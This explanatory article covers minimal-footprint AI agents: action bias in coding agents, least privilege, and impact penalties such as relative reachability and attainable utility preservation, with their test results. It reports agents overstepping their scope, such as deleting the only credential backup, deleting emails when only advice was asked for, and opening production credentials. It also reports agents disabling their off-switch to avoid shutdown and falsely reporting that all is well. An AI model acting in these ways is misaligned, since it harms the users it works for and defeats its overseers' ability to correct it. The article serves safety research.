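# Action bias and minimal-footprint behaviour in the design of AI agents

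## What does it mean for an AI agent to do the minimum?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. It has a minimal footprint if it completes the task using only the changes, resources and permissions required. Two largely separate bodies of research examine whether engineers can build such agents and why they so often build agents that do more. Since about 2012, theorists have studied how to give a powerful AI a goal without also permitting everything that might help achieve it. In 2025 and 2026, experimenters had agents based on language models work on code, files and inboxes, and counted how often the agents overstepped.

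When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, a short program that checks whether part of a larger one works, the agent can correct the faulty line, correct it and also rewrite three files that nobody mentioned, ask a question, or change nothing. Changing nothing is the right choice if a colleague has already fixed the fault.

The programmer is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Work on delegation to AI uses the word as the law of agency does. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the legal idea to AI, so that an agent acts for the principal, under the principal's control, and within the scope the principal has granted. In computer security, the word has almost the opposite meaning. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder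 defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, so an agent with its own login would count as one.

Rewriting the three extra files is a side effect, meaning a change the task did not require. Theorists usually explain side effects in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and a score called the reward. The agent looks for the policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation, that earns the most reward. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the example of an agent that has to push a box from one spot to another as quickly as possible. Its designers included travel time in its model of the room but overlooked the rug, so the best policy under that model can run straight over the rug and leave it dirty. A reward of 1 for a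 passing test and 0 for a failing one has the same flaw, because the one-line fix and the fix with three rewritten files both score 1. Not every side effect is worth avoiding, though. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the owner may prefer some dirt if the way round the rug takes ten times as long.

The null action, or no-op, is doing nothing at a given step. It differs from an agent's default action, which is whatever the agent does when its instructions do not settle the matter. The default may be to act, to ask or to do nothing. If a programmer says "fix the test" without saying whether the agent may edit a library that other teams share, the default determines whether the agent edits the library, asks first or leaves it alone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for a missing fact ("Which of these two reports do you mean?") from requests for permission ("May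 I delete this one permanently?"), since an agent can know every fact and still lack permission.

Some agents tend to act even when the right choice is to do nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measures this action bias using 200 real bug reports. The researchers installed the correct fix before the agent started, then gave it the report as if the bug were still there. The agents edited the working code anyway in 35 to 65% of cases. Stale reports are not rare in real projects. The paper cites an earlier finding that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

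### Few changes, little access, little optimisation

Doing the minimum can mean any of three things, and an agent can do one of them while failing at another.

One meaning of doing the minimum is making few changes to the world. *Low impact*, an entry on advanced AI safety in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an agent that would do its task with a "minimum footprint". One way to gauge that footprint is to compare the result with what would have happened had the agent taken the null action. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Pochampally treats the move as a reasonable reading of the request but sees permanent deletion as a different matter, even though the user's words are the same.

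Doing the minimum can also mean using few resources and permissions. In one example from *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents, four agents were asked to move an old database to a new layout. All four opened the live system's credentials, although they could have used environment variables, which are named slots that let a program use a password without the agent reading it. Opening a file alters nothing, so counting changes would miss this. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both unauthorised changes and unauthorised access. It defines an overeager action as one that the prompt did not authorise, openly or by implication, and that either changed something or read from a place on a list of sensitive locations, such as a folder of access keys.

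An agent can also stay within the access its task needs and still change too much. Qu and colleagues gave four agents a folder to tidy. It held two pieces of junk, two project files and an old-looking backup that was the only copy of the production credentials. Tidying the folder required the ability to delete things in it, and three of the four agents deleted the backup.

The minimum may also concern how hard the agent tries. Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) explains why an agent that changes little may still not be mild. It might work as hard as it could to push its impact towards zero, even freezing everything within reach so that nothing changes, which would count as low impact by its own measure. A mild agent may also have a large impact.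 For example, a coding agent that accepts the first thing that makes the test pass may reinstall every library on the machine.

Researchers have not settled even what "low impact" means. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the theory, lists the definition of the term as an unsolved problem, along with practical ones.

Refusing a task is not a way of doing the minimum, because the task remains undone. An agent that declines to change the code leaves the smallest possible footprint, but the test still fails. Pochampally reserves refusal for actions that are wrong for a reason other than missing permission or missing facts, such as being harmful. Three annotators labelled his everyday scenarios. At least two of them agreed on 149 scenarios, and the agreed label was refusal in only one.

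Doing the minimum also requires doing the job properly. An agent could get rid of the failure by deleting the test, which takes one small edit, no special access and hardly any thought, but leaves the bug in place. "Fewest changes" has to mean the fewest among the ways of completing the task, so an agent has to understand the task before it can do the minimum. If the bug is already gone, an agent that checks, finds nothing to repair and says so has done its job. Researchers call leaving things as they are "abstention", which can be correct, as here, or mistaken.

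### Why a goal without limits invites excess

In Disney's version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. According to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, telling the broomstick when to stop would not have been enough to prevent this.

Give the broomstick a goal with sensible limits. It scores U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and U = 0 otherwise. That is one cauldron, one deadline, and a top score that a modest number of buckets should reach. But the broomstick picks the policy with the highest expected score, and since the score can only be 1 or 0, the expected score is simply the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite gets to 1. The broomstick's camera may be faulty, or its memory of pouring may be corrupt. Say it puts the chance at 0.999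 after ten buckets and reckons that an eleventh would raise it to 0.9992. The eleventh bucket wins, and the same sum then favours a twelfth. There can be an endless series of policies, each more laborious than the one before and each slightly better by the broomstick's lights:

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

So the agent keeps increasing its effort until it can exert no more. A small penalty for each bucket would make it stop pouring once the gain from another bucket fell below the penalty, but would not stop it from pursuing certainty in other ways that the designer had not thought to penalise.

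A better repair is to change how the broomstick chooses a policy. If it accepts any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95, it can fill the cauldron, reach that figure and stop. Arbital cautiously treats this as a properly bounded task. But flooding the workshop also meets the 0.95 threshold, so the rule still permits this excess, though it no longer requires it. The rule also doesn't limit what the broomstick does after 1 pm.

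Yudkowsky makes a related point with an AI whose users want it to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The difficulty is getting it to "just paint the damn cars pink". It might paint everything in the world pink in case some of it is a car, use self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the last car is done, or gather far more resources than painting needs. Low-impact design relies on the hope that "big change" will be simpler to teach a machine than "bad change", which depends on most of what people value. The example also casts doubt on that hope, because owners will notice the new colour, and presumably the principal wants them to. An AI that tampered with their eyesight to keep the change small would still satisfy the literal wording of a low-impact rule.

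Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky with a different approach, in which the AI takes "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. Because people reject plans with huge side effects, the AI would learn to avoid them, and researchers would turn to special theory later for whatever proved hard to learn. Developers of language-model agents have mostly relied on learning, and these agents do not rank every possible policy by expected score as the broomstick does. The cauldron argument is therefore a poor guide to how a coding agent will handle a failing test. It does show that a finite goal gives a system no reason to stop if the system pushes its chance of success as high as it will go.

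### Where the idea came from

The oldest precursor of minimal-footprint behaviour is a rule for ordinary software, that every program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a working note about a shared operating system, credited the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer wanted to make even potential unnecessary connections between programs impossible, so that auditors would have fewer possible faults to rule out. Most of the violations he found came from short-term programming convenience. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the principle to users as well as programs, chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They paired it with fail-safe defaults, under which nobody has access until someone grants it.

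Least privilege restrains a program from outside, regardless of its goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered building the restraint into the goals themselves. He used the term "domesticity" for designs whose goals limit the range of things an AI tries to interfere with. In the comments on *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group post about that chapter, one reader was surprised that Bostrom thought this easier than specifying human values directly. Bostrom had explained earlier in the book how a goal as modest as making exactly ten paperclips could still lead an AI to cover the universe in computing machinery.

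Yudkowsky's pink-car example is part of a plan for task-based AI, which carries out limited orders from its users and does not pursue long-range aims of its own. His principle of minimality applies the same restraint to the AI's thinking. Under this principle, the builders of the first very advanced AI should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the machine, which may not be the plan with the fewest risky-looking actions. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) sought a general definition of low impact that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if someone gave it a dangerous goal.

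### Overreach and passivity

An agent can do too much or too little, and it can do too much without causing any damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails before sending its suggestions. Emily checks and finds that nothing important is missing. But she had asked for advice, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent failed her regardless of the damage, because she has less reason to trust it with the next job and may have to answer at work for what it did.

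Passivity is harder to spot because nothing happens. An agent may leave a bug in the code and report that all is well, for example. An agent that asks before every step makes a milder version of the same mistake, because its principal has to supervise work the agent was meant to take over.

Any proposal for restraining agents has to account for both overreach and failure to act, because reducing one can increase the other. Gloaguen and colleagues found this trade-off when they told GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to reproduce each bug before either fixing it or abstaining. The model then left already-repaired code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. But on 150 bugs that an earlier patch had failed to fix, where the right response was always to edit the code, the same instruction increased how often the model left the code alone from 77% to 94%.

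## How can an agent's impact on the world be measured and penalised?

One remedy for side effects is to charge the agent for changing the world at all, so that breaking a vase costs it something even if its designers never thought about vases. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the idea as a formula:

U = u − μR

The agent tries to maximise U. The term u is its score for the task, such as filtering spam. R is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact, and μ sets how heavily that penalty weighs against the task score.

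Armstrong and Levinstein put a ceiling on the task score, u, and want scores near it to be fairly easy to reach. Without a ceiling, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of damage. For example, a spam filter that earned a point for every unwanted message it prevented might score highest by shutting down the internet. The impact penalty, R, has no ceiling, so it always grows with impact.

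Most of the difficulty lies in defining R. It has to compare the world the agent leaves behind with some other world, and Armstrong and Levinstein choose one in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a nonzero probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. An AI has low impact if the future given X is much like the future given ¬X.

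The two futures always differ physically, though. Almost every particle ends up in a different place, and the differences grow with time. Even the differences that matter to people may be due to chance. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day and serves apricots instead of biscuits. This changes the voter's mood, so they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins a very close race. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. They want R to detect changes that are both important and foreseeable.

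Their most concrete proposal is to describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values these facts take in a world w, the penalty is the largest shift in probability that the AI's presence causes:

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

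The items on the list don't have to be valuable in themselves. The hope is that no AI could take over the world without changing some of them. Another proposal is to take a large set of possible goals and check that knowing whether the AI was on makes little difference to how well any of them is expected to be met. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider detectability. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving trace probably had little impact. An AI's impact could similarly be measured by how much data from the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether it had ever run.

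A measure of impact based on a list of physical facts can go badly wrong if the list contains the wrong quantities. *Low impact agency* describes an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. So designers need to build in some idea of what people care about, although much of the appeal of low impact was that they might not have to.

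The penalty also applies to impact that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet would have a large impact. They propose that one AI work out the x-coordinate and another the y-coordinate, where each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so a correct coordinate earns the task score and has almost no impact. Both AIs therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can tell that the other is running.

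### Counting the states an agent can still reach

According to *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019), very little published work built on Armstrong's first suggestions for five years. The two proposals that revived the subject measured the agent's own options instead of the long list of facts about the world.

Both treat the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, each a complete description of the situation, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. The first proposal, relative reachability, comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It begins with how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

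reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes longer journeys count for less. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps away has a reachability of about 0.61. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

The simplest penalty would be 1 − reach(s; s′), where s is the present state and s′ is the baseline, for now the state in which the agent has done nothing. This penalises all irreversible acts equally. Once an agent has broken one vase beyond repair, it has incurred the maximum penalty of 1 and can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

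Relative reachability looks at every state, including those other than the baseline, and averages the loss:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0 )

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. If we ignore everything else, including the robot's position, a room with two vases has four states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. With γ = 1, a robot that has touched nothing can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can still reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one and the penalty rises to 0.75, so breaking the second vase is now penalised too.

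The agent's total reward at each step is the task reward minus β times this penalty, where β has the same role as Armstrong and Levinstein's μ. Krakovna and colleagues use this weighting to separate side effects from effects the task needs. An agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. An agent crossing a room saves only a second or two by walking through a vase, and that gain is too small to outweigh the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also stop the agent from making the omelette.

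Discounting also makes the penalty depend on how much harder states become to reach. If an agent moves a file to the Trash, the states in which the file is back in its folder are a few steps further away, so the penalty is small. If it deletes the only copy, those states become unreachable and the penalty is larger.

### Attainable utility preservation

People usually care less about reaching one exact state than about being able to get things done. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures impact in terms of goals rather than states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them.

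The measure relies on Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then pursues a given goal as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. If the goal is to arrange flowers in a vase, knocking the vase to the floor has a Q-value of 0, because the agent can no longer achieve the goal. Walking round the vase has a high Q-value even though it makes no immediate progress, because the agent can still arrange the flowers later.

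Write Q_i(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s under auxiliary goal i, and ∅ for the null action. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here R is the task reward (no longer Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty), and λ sets the strength of the restraint. The penalty is divided by Scale(s) because the units of reward are arbitrary, and doubling all the auxiliary rewards should not double the agent's caution. Turner and colleagues usually set Scale(s) to the sum of Q_i(s, ∅), the total of what the agent could attain on each auxiliary goal if it did nothing now. An action that made every auxiliary goal impossible would then have a scaled penalty of exactly 1. Another option is to divide by the penalty for some mild action. Barnett describes Turner's suggestion of a device that uses a tiny amount of energy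 to make one paperclip, so that the agent measures its impact in paperclips.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in small simulated worlds the agents still behaved conservatively. The reasoning is that an agent that can achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. For example, damaging a factory's expensive equipment makes it harder to make every kind of widget, including whichever kind the owners turn out to want. Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it after seeing what the agent does, so until then the agent needs to keep the correct goal achievable. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said that he had no formal explanation of why random goals should work when he wrote the paper.

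Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas the vertical bars in the attainable utility preservation penalty mean that the agent is also penalised for becoming more capable. This matters when an agent's operators are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it can achieve none of its auxiliary goals from then on, but if it hides in the factory, it can achieve them all. A penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding, and the operators would have an agent they couldn't correct. Penalising gains removes that loophole, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can also get in the way of changes for the better.

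Krakovna and colleagues show that both measures have the same form. Each adds up differences between the baseline and the present state, either in how reachable other states are or in how much reward different goals could yield. A designer can therefore combine parts of the two, for example by penalising gains in reachability as well as losses.

Both also measure what the agent can do, which isn't quite what people worry about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes this criticism and focuses on preserving what humans can do. When a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters is the owner's. On AXRP, Turner said that the robot's options are much easier to write down than a person's, and argued that they can stand in for the owner's to some extent. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, their losses are limited. The argument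 is weaker where the robot's abilities differ from the owner's. If the robot could glue the vase together in a second, the measures would record little loss, even if the owner never asked it to make the repair.

### Which world should the agent's actions be compared with?

Each of these formulas needs a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure an agent's impact, not to judge how well the agent performs. If a stranger smashes a vase while the agent stands idle, the smashed vase is part of the baseline and the agent is not penalised for it.

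The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent first found it. Under this baseline, an agent would be penalised even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It would also have a reason to stop other people from doing things, a behaviour researchers call interference. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulation of a sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no state with sushi in it is reachable any more. An agent whose only task is to cross the restaurant can prevent that loss by taking the dish off the belt on its way.

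To remove the incentive, the agent can compare the present with the world as it would be now if it had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by intervening. That world is called the inaction baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein's "never switched on" is a version of it.

The inaction baseline creates a different problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose the belt carries a vase instead of sushi, the vase will smash if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase is smashed in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, so the agent can keep incurring a penalty for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. To avoid this, the agent lifts the vase off, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed, which is called offsetting. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave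 a grimmer example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, to keep the world the same.

Turner and colleagues answered with the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares taking an action with doing nothing at that step only, starting from the current state of the world. Lifting the vase off the belt incurs a penalty once, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so smashing it would count as a new impact. The baseline also gives the agent no incentive to interfere with the customer's sushi.

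But comparing one step at a time can miss delayed consequences. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the pavement, it would break even if the agent did nothing. An example from Turner and colleagues shows how large the error can be. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, the paper's usual setting. Disabling the switch at once is then worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because Q-values assume the best possible behaviour afterwards, which here means disabling the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would make it 250.

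The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for some time, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. In the off-switch example, one prediction ends with the agent running and the other with it off, so the comparison captures the full difference.

Rollouts do not give an agent a reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, but the agent has to open the door to get out. Once it is outside, the default includes both the open door and the broken vase, so it gains nothing by closing the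 door. Krakovna said on AXRP that the stepwise baseline would even penalise closing it, because that changes what would otherwise happen.

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier, but here its owner wants it to. The example changed Krakovna's mind about the stepwise baseline, which she had favoured in 2018. An agent should be free to undo an effect that was only a means to its task, like the open door, but not one that was the goal, like the rescue of the vase. The stepwise baseline rules out undoing either. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to comparing against inaction from the start, and used the task reward to stop the agent from undoing the rescue. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than only once for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to smash the vase afterwards.

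This makes the reward harder to write. Filan objected on AXRP that nobody could list all the good things that should follow from a cure for cancer, and Krakovna agreed that she had no good answer. She mentioned the possibility of resetting the baseline once the agent finishes its task, so that the cure becomes part of the default, but called this a bit hacky. *Low impact agency* suggests a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse an old change that people may have come to rely on.

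Turner argued for the stepwise baseline because people react to what an agent does, and he thought their reactions should become part of the new default. An agent that compares the current world with one frozen before those reactions may end up working against them. On the AXRP podcast, he conceded that the formula does not distinguish between a person stepping in to correct the agent and wind blowing through a door, and said he did not know how to keep the baseline's benefits without this fault.

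All the inaction baselines also assume that there is such a thing as doing nothing. In a simulated world the designer adds a null action to the list of moves, but a car that does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a crash is the default at every moment, an agent driving the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving, and each kind of task would need its own. Turner tentatively suggests that a good null action preserves the agent's ability to do whatever people might later ask of it. Stopping immediately often preserves that ability, but not when the agent is driving a car at 60 miles an hour.

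### Rewarding an agent for the tasks that may come next

"Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks" (2020) also tries to explain why side effects matter. In its account, breaking a vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. If nobody were going to use the room again, the broken vase would make no difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could carry out other tasks.

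Nobody knows what the next task will be, so the method treats every state of the world as a possible goal and, in the paper, gives each the same probability. Let F(i) be the probability of future task i, and N_i the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from where it now stands. In a world without chance, the extra reward is

β × D × Σ F(i) γ^(N_i)

D is the probability that the current task ends at this moment and a new one begins. β is the weight given to the future, which Krakovna and colleagues set as high as they can while still letting the agent finish its current task.

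In this form, the method again gives the agent a reason to interfere in the sushi restaurant. The problem appears even in a world with only two states, one where the sushi is on the belt and one where someone has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the first state turns into the second, but the agent can hold the dish where it is. This keeps both future tasks possible, whereas only one remains possible once the sushi is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent does better by interfering whenever F(on the belt) is greater than (1 − γ) × F(eaten). With γ = 0.99, this holds if a future task involving uneaten sushi is just over a hundredth as likely as the other one.

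The proposed solution adds an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start, for instance by doing nothing. Both agents pursue the same future goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have reached it. In the formula, N_i becomes the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the real agent is 3 steps from a goal and the imaginary one is 5 steps away, the reward is γ⁵, so being closer brings no benefit. If the real agent is 8 steps away because it has damaged something, the reward falls to γ⁸. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the imaginary agent's world, no task involving that sushi can earn a reward, so the real agent has no incentive to interfere with the dish.

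This work also defined interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy would score better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the extra reward remains. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method avoids this incentive in deterministic environments, where it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Their method therefore provides a justification for the relative reachability formula, which researchers had first reached by intuition.

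Chance complicates the comparison. Suppose that a person who comes into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. It can't distinguish the two cases using an average over both. In a simulation, a programmer can replay the same random numbers with and without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

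### How strong should the penalty be?

A measure of impact still has to be weighed against the task, and the weight decides whether the agent does too much or too little. A small example shows both failures. A robot has to cross a room. The short route earns it 6 but breaks a vase, a longer route earns 4, and standing still earns 0. Its three auxiliary goals are putting flowers in the vase, getting back to the door, and opening the window. Each is worth 5 if the robot stands still. Either route takes it away from the door, which lowers the value of that goal to 3.5, and neither affects the window. For simplicity, each route counts as one action, and the measure of impact is the average change across the three goals, without further scaling.

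| | Stand still | Longer route | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Attainable value: flowers in the vase | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Attainable value: back at the door | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attainable value: window open | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty (average change) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 5/3 |

Crossing the room costs 0.5 by either route, and breaking the vase adds 5/3. The robot takes the longer route in preference to the short one if

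4 − 0.5λ > 6 − (0.5 + 5/3)λ

which simplifies to (5/3)λ > 2, or λ > 1.2. Below that, it breaks the vase. But the longer route has a penalty too, and once 4 − 0.5λ falls below 0 the robot does better by not moving. That happens when λ is above 8. At λ = 1 the vase breaks, at λ = 2 the robot walks round it, and at λ = 9 the vase is safe because the robot never sets out.

The wide gap between 1.2 and 8 depends on the numbers in this example. If the longer route earned only 1, it would be worse than standing still for any λ above 2 and worse than the short route for any λ below 3, so no setting would make the robot walk round the vase. As the designer lowered λ from a high value, the robot would switch from doing nothing to breaking the vase at a λ of about 2.8.

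Armstrong and Levinstein feared such a jump. A designer could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. But the designer might take a million small steps with no effect, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Turner and colleagues were more hopeful about the same procedure. In their small test environments, it seemed possible to lower λ until the agent behaved effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough.

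The choice of auxiliary goals matters as much as λ. Without the flower goal, both routes have the same penalty, so if the robot moves at all, it takes the short one and breaks the vase, whatever the value of λ. Random goals over all the states of a small simulated room will nearly always include some that depend on the vase, but a short list written by hand may not.

A good value of λ also does not carry over from one task to another. If the task rewards in the example were ten times as large, the limits would be 12 and 80. Dividing by Scale(s) corrects for the units of the auxiliary goals but not for those of the task. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could not pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

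Some later designs avoid having to choose how heavily to weigh impact against task reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps five objectives separate and ranks them, with a version of attainable utility preservation above task reward. No gain on the task can then justify extra impact. In the robot example as it stands, a strict ranking of this kind would keep the robot by the door, because even the careful route has a penalty of 0.5 and standing still has none.

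Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let λ change while the agent is working. They keep the shape of Turner's penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple rules of thumb. After each action the system records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 for how badly it turned out, and adjusts the penalty:

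new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

The user picks α, the average loss they will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.05, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless actions cancel the effect of one fully harmful one. In the long run, the average loss settles at or below 5%, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

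The proof holds only if the agent always takes the baseline action above some λ, and if that action is safe. Deferring to a person or leaving a file alone is often safe, but doing nothing at the wheel of a moving car is not. The system also learns how cautious to be from harm that has already happened. This is tolerable when the harm is a bad code edit that someone can revert, but much less so when it is the irreversible damage that impact measures were meant to prevent.

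## Do impact penalties work?

A penalty that looks sensible as a formula can still lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, so researchers built small simulated worlds to catch such behaviour. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, tiny rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. Each room had one possible side effect. These were pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. Completing the task earned 1 point. The researchers subtracted 2 points from their own score if the agent caused the side effect, but the agent did not see that deduction.

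In tests across five rooms, an ordinary reinforcement learner got a crate stuck, hit a person and disabled its off-switch. An agent with a penalty based on 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals avoided the side effect in every room. In the off-switch room, it accepted shutdown before finishing its task.

An agent using relative reachability failed in two test rooms, disabling the off-switch in one and putting the vase back in the other. Turner and colleagues reproduced both failures by changing one part of their own method at a time. Their agent disabled the off-switch when it was penalised only for losses, and put the vase back when its baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. They expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used a better baseline and also penalised gains. The experiment is stronger evidence for that baseline and the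 penalty on gains than for measuring goals instead of states.

Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. But the agent that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room, and nobody can give an agent a perfect model of a company's servers. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the off-switch.

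### A larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, provided a much harder test, with billions of possible states compared with dozens in the gridworlds. It turns Conway's Game of Life into a game for learning agents. Each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live square survives only with two or three live neighbours. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread far. The agent moves around the grid creating and destroying live cells, either to build patterns in marked areas or to remove red cells. The grid also contains green patterns unrelated to the task or the reward, so damage to them counts as a side effect.

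*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used only one auxiliary goal, because learning to pursue 30 random goals in a world this size would have taken far too long. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number, which had no obvious meaning, became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal, which supplied the Q-values for the penalty, and then usually 3.9 million steps learning the real task with the penalty in place. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

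| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced the damage in every task, and in two of the four the agent also earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn. But they scored the agents on the same levels used for training, usually a set of eight, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked poorly, the reverse of the gridworld result, and the researchers could not explain why.

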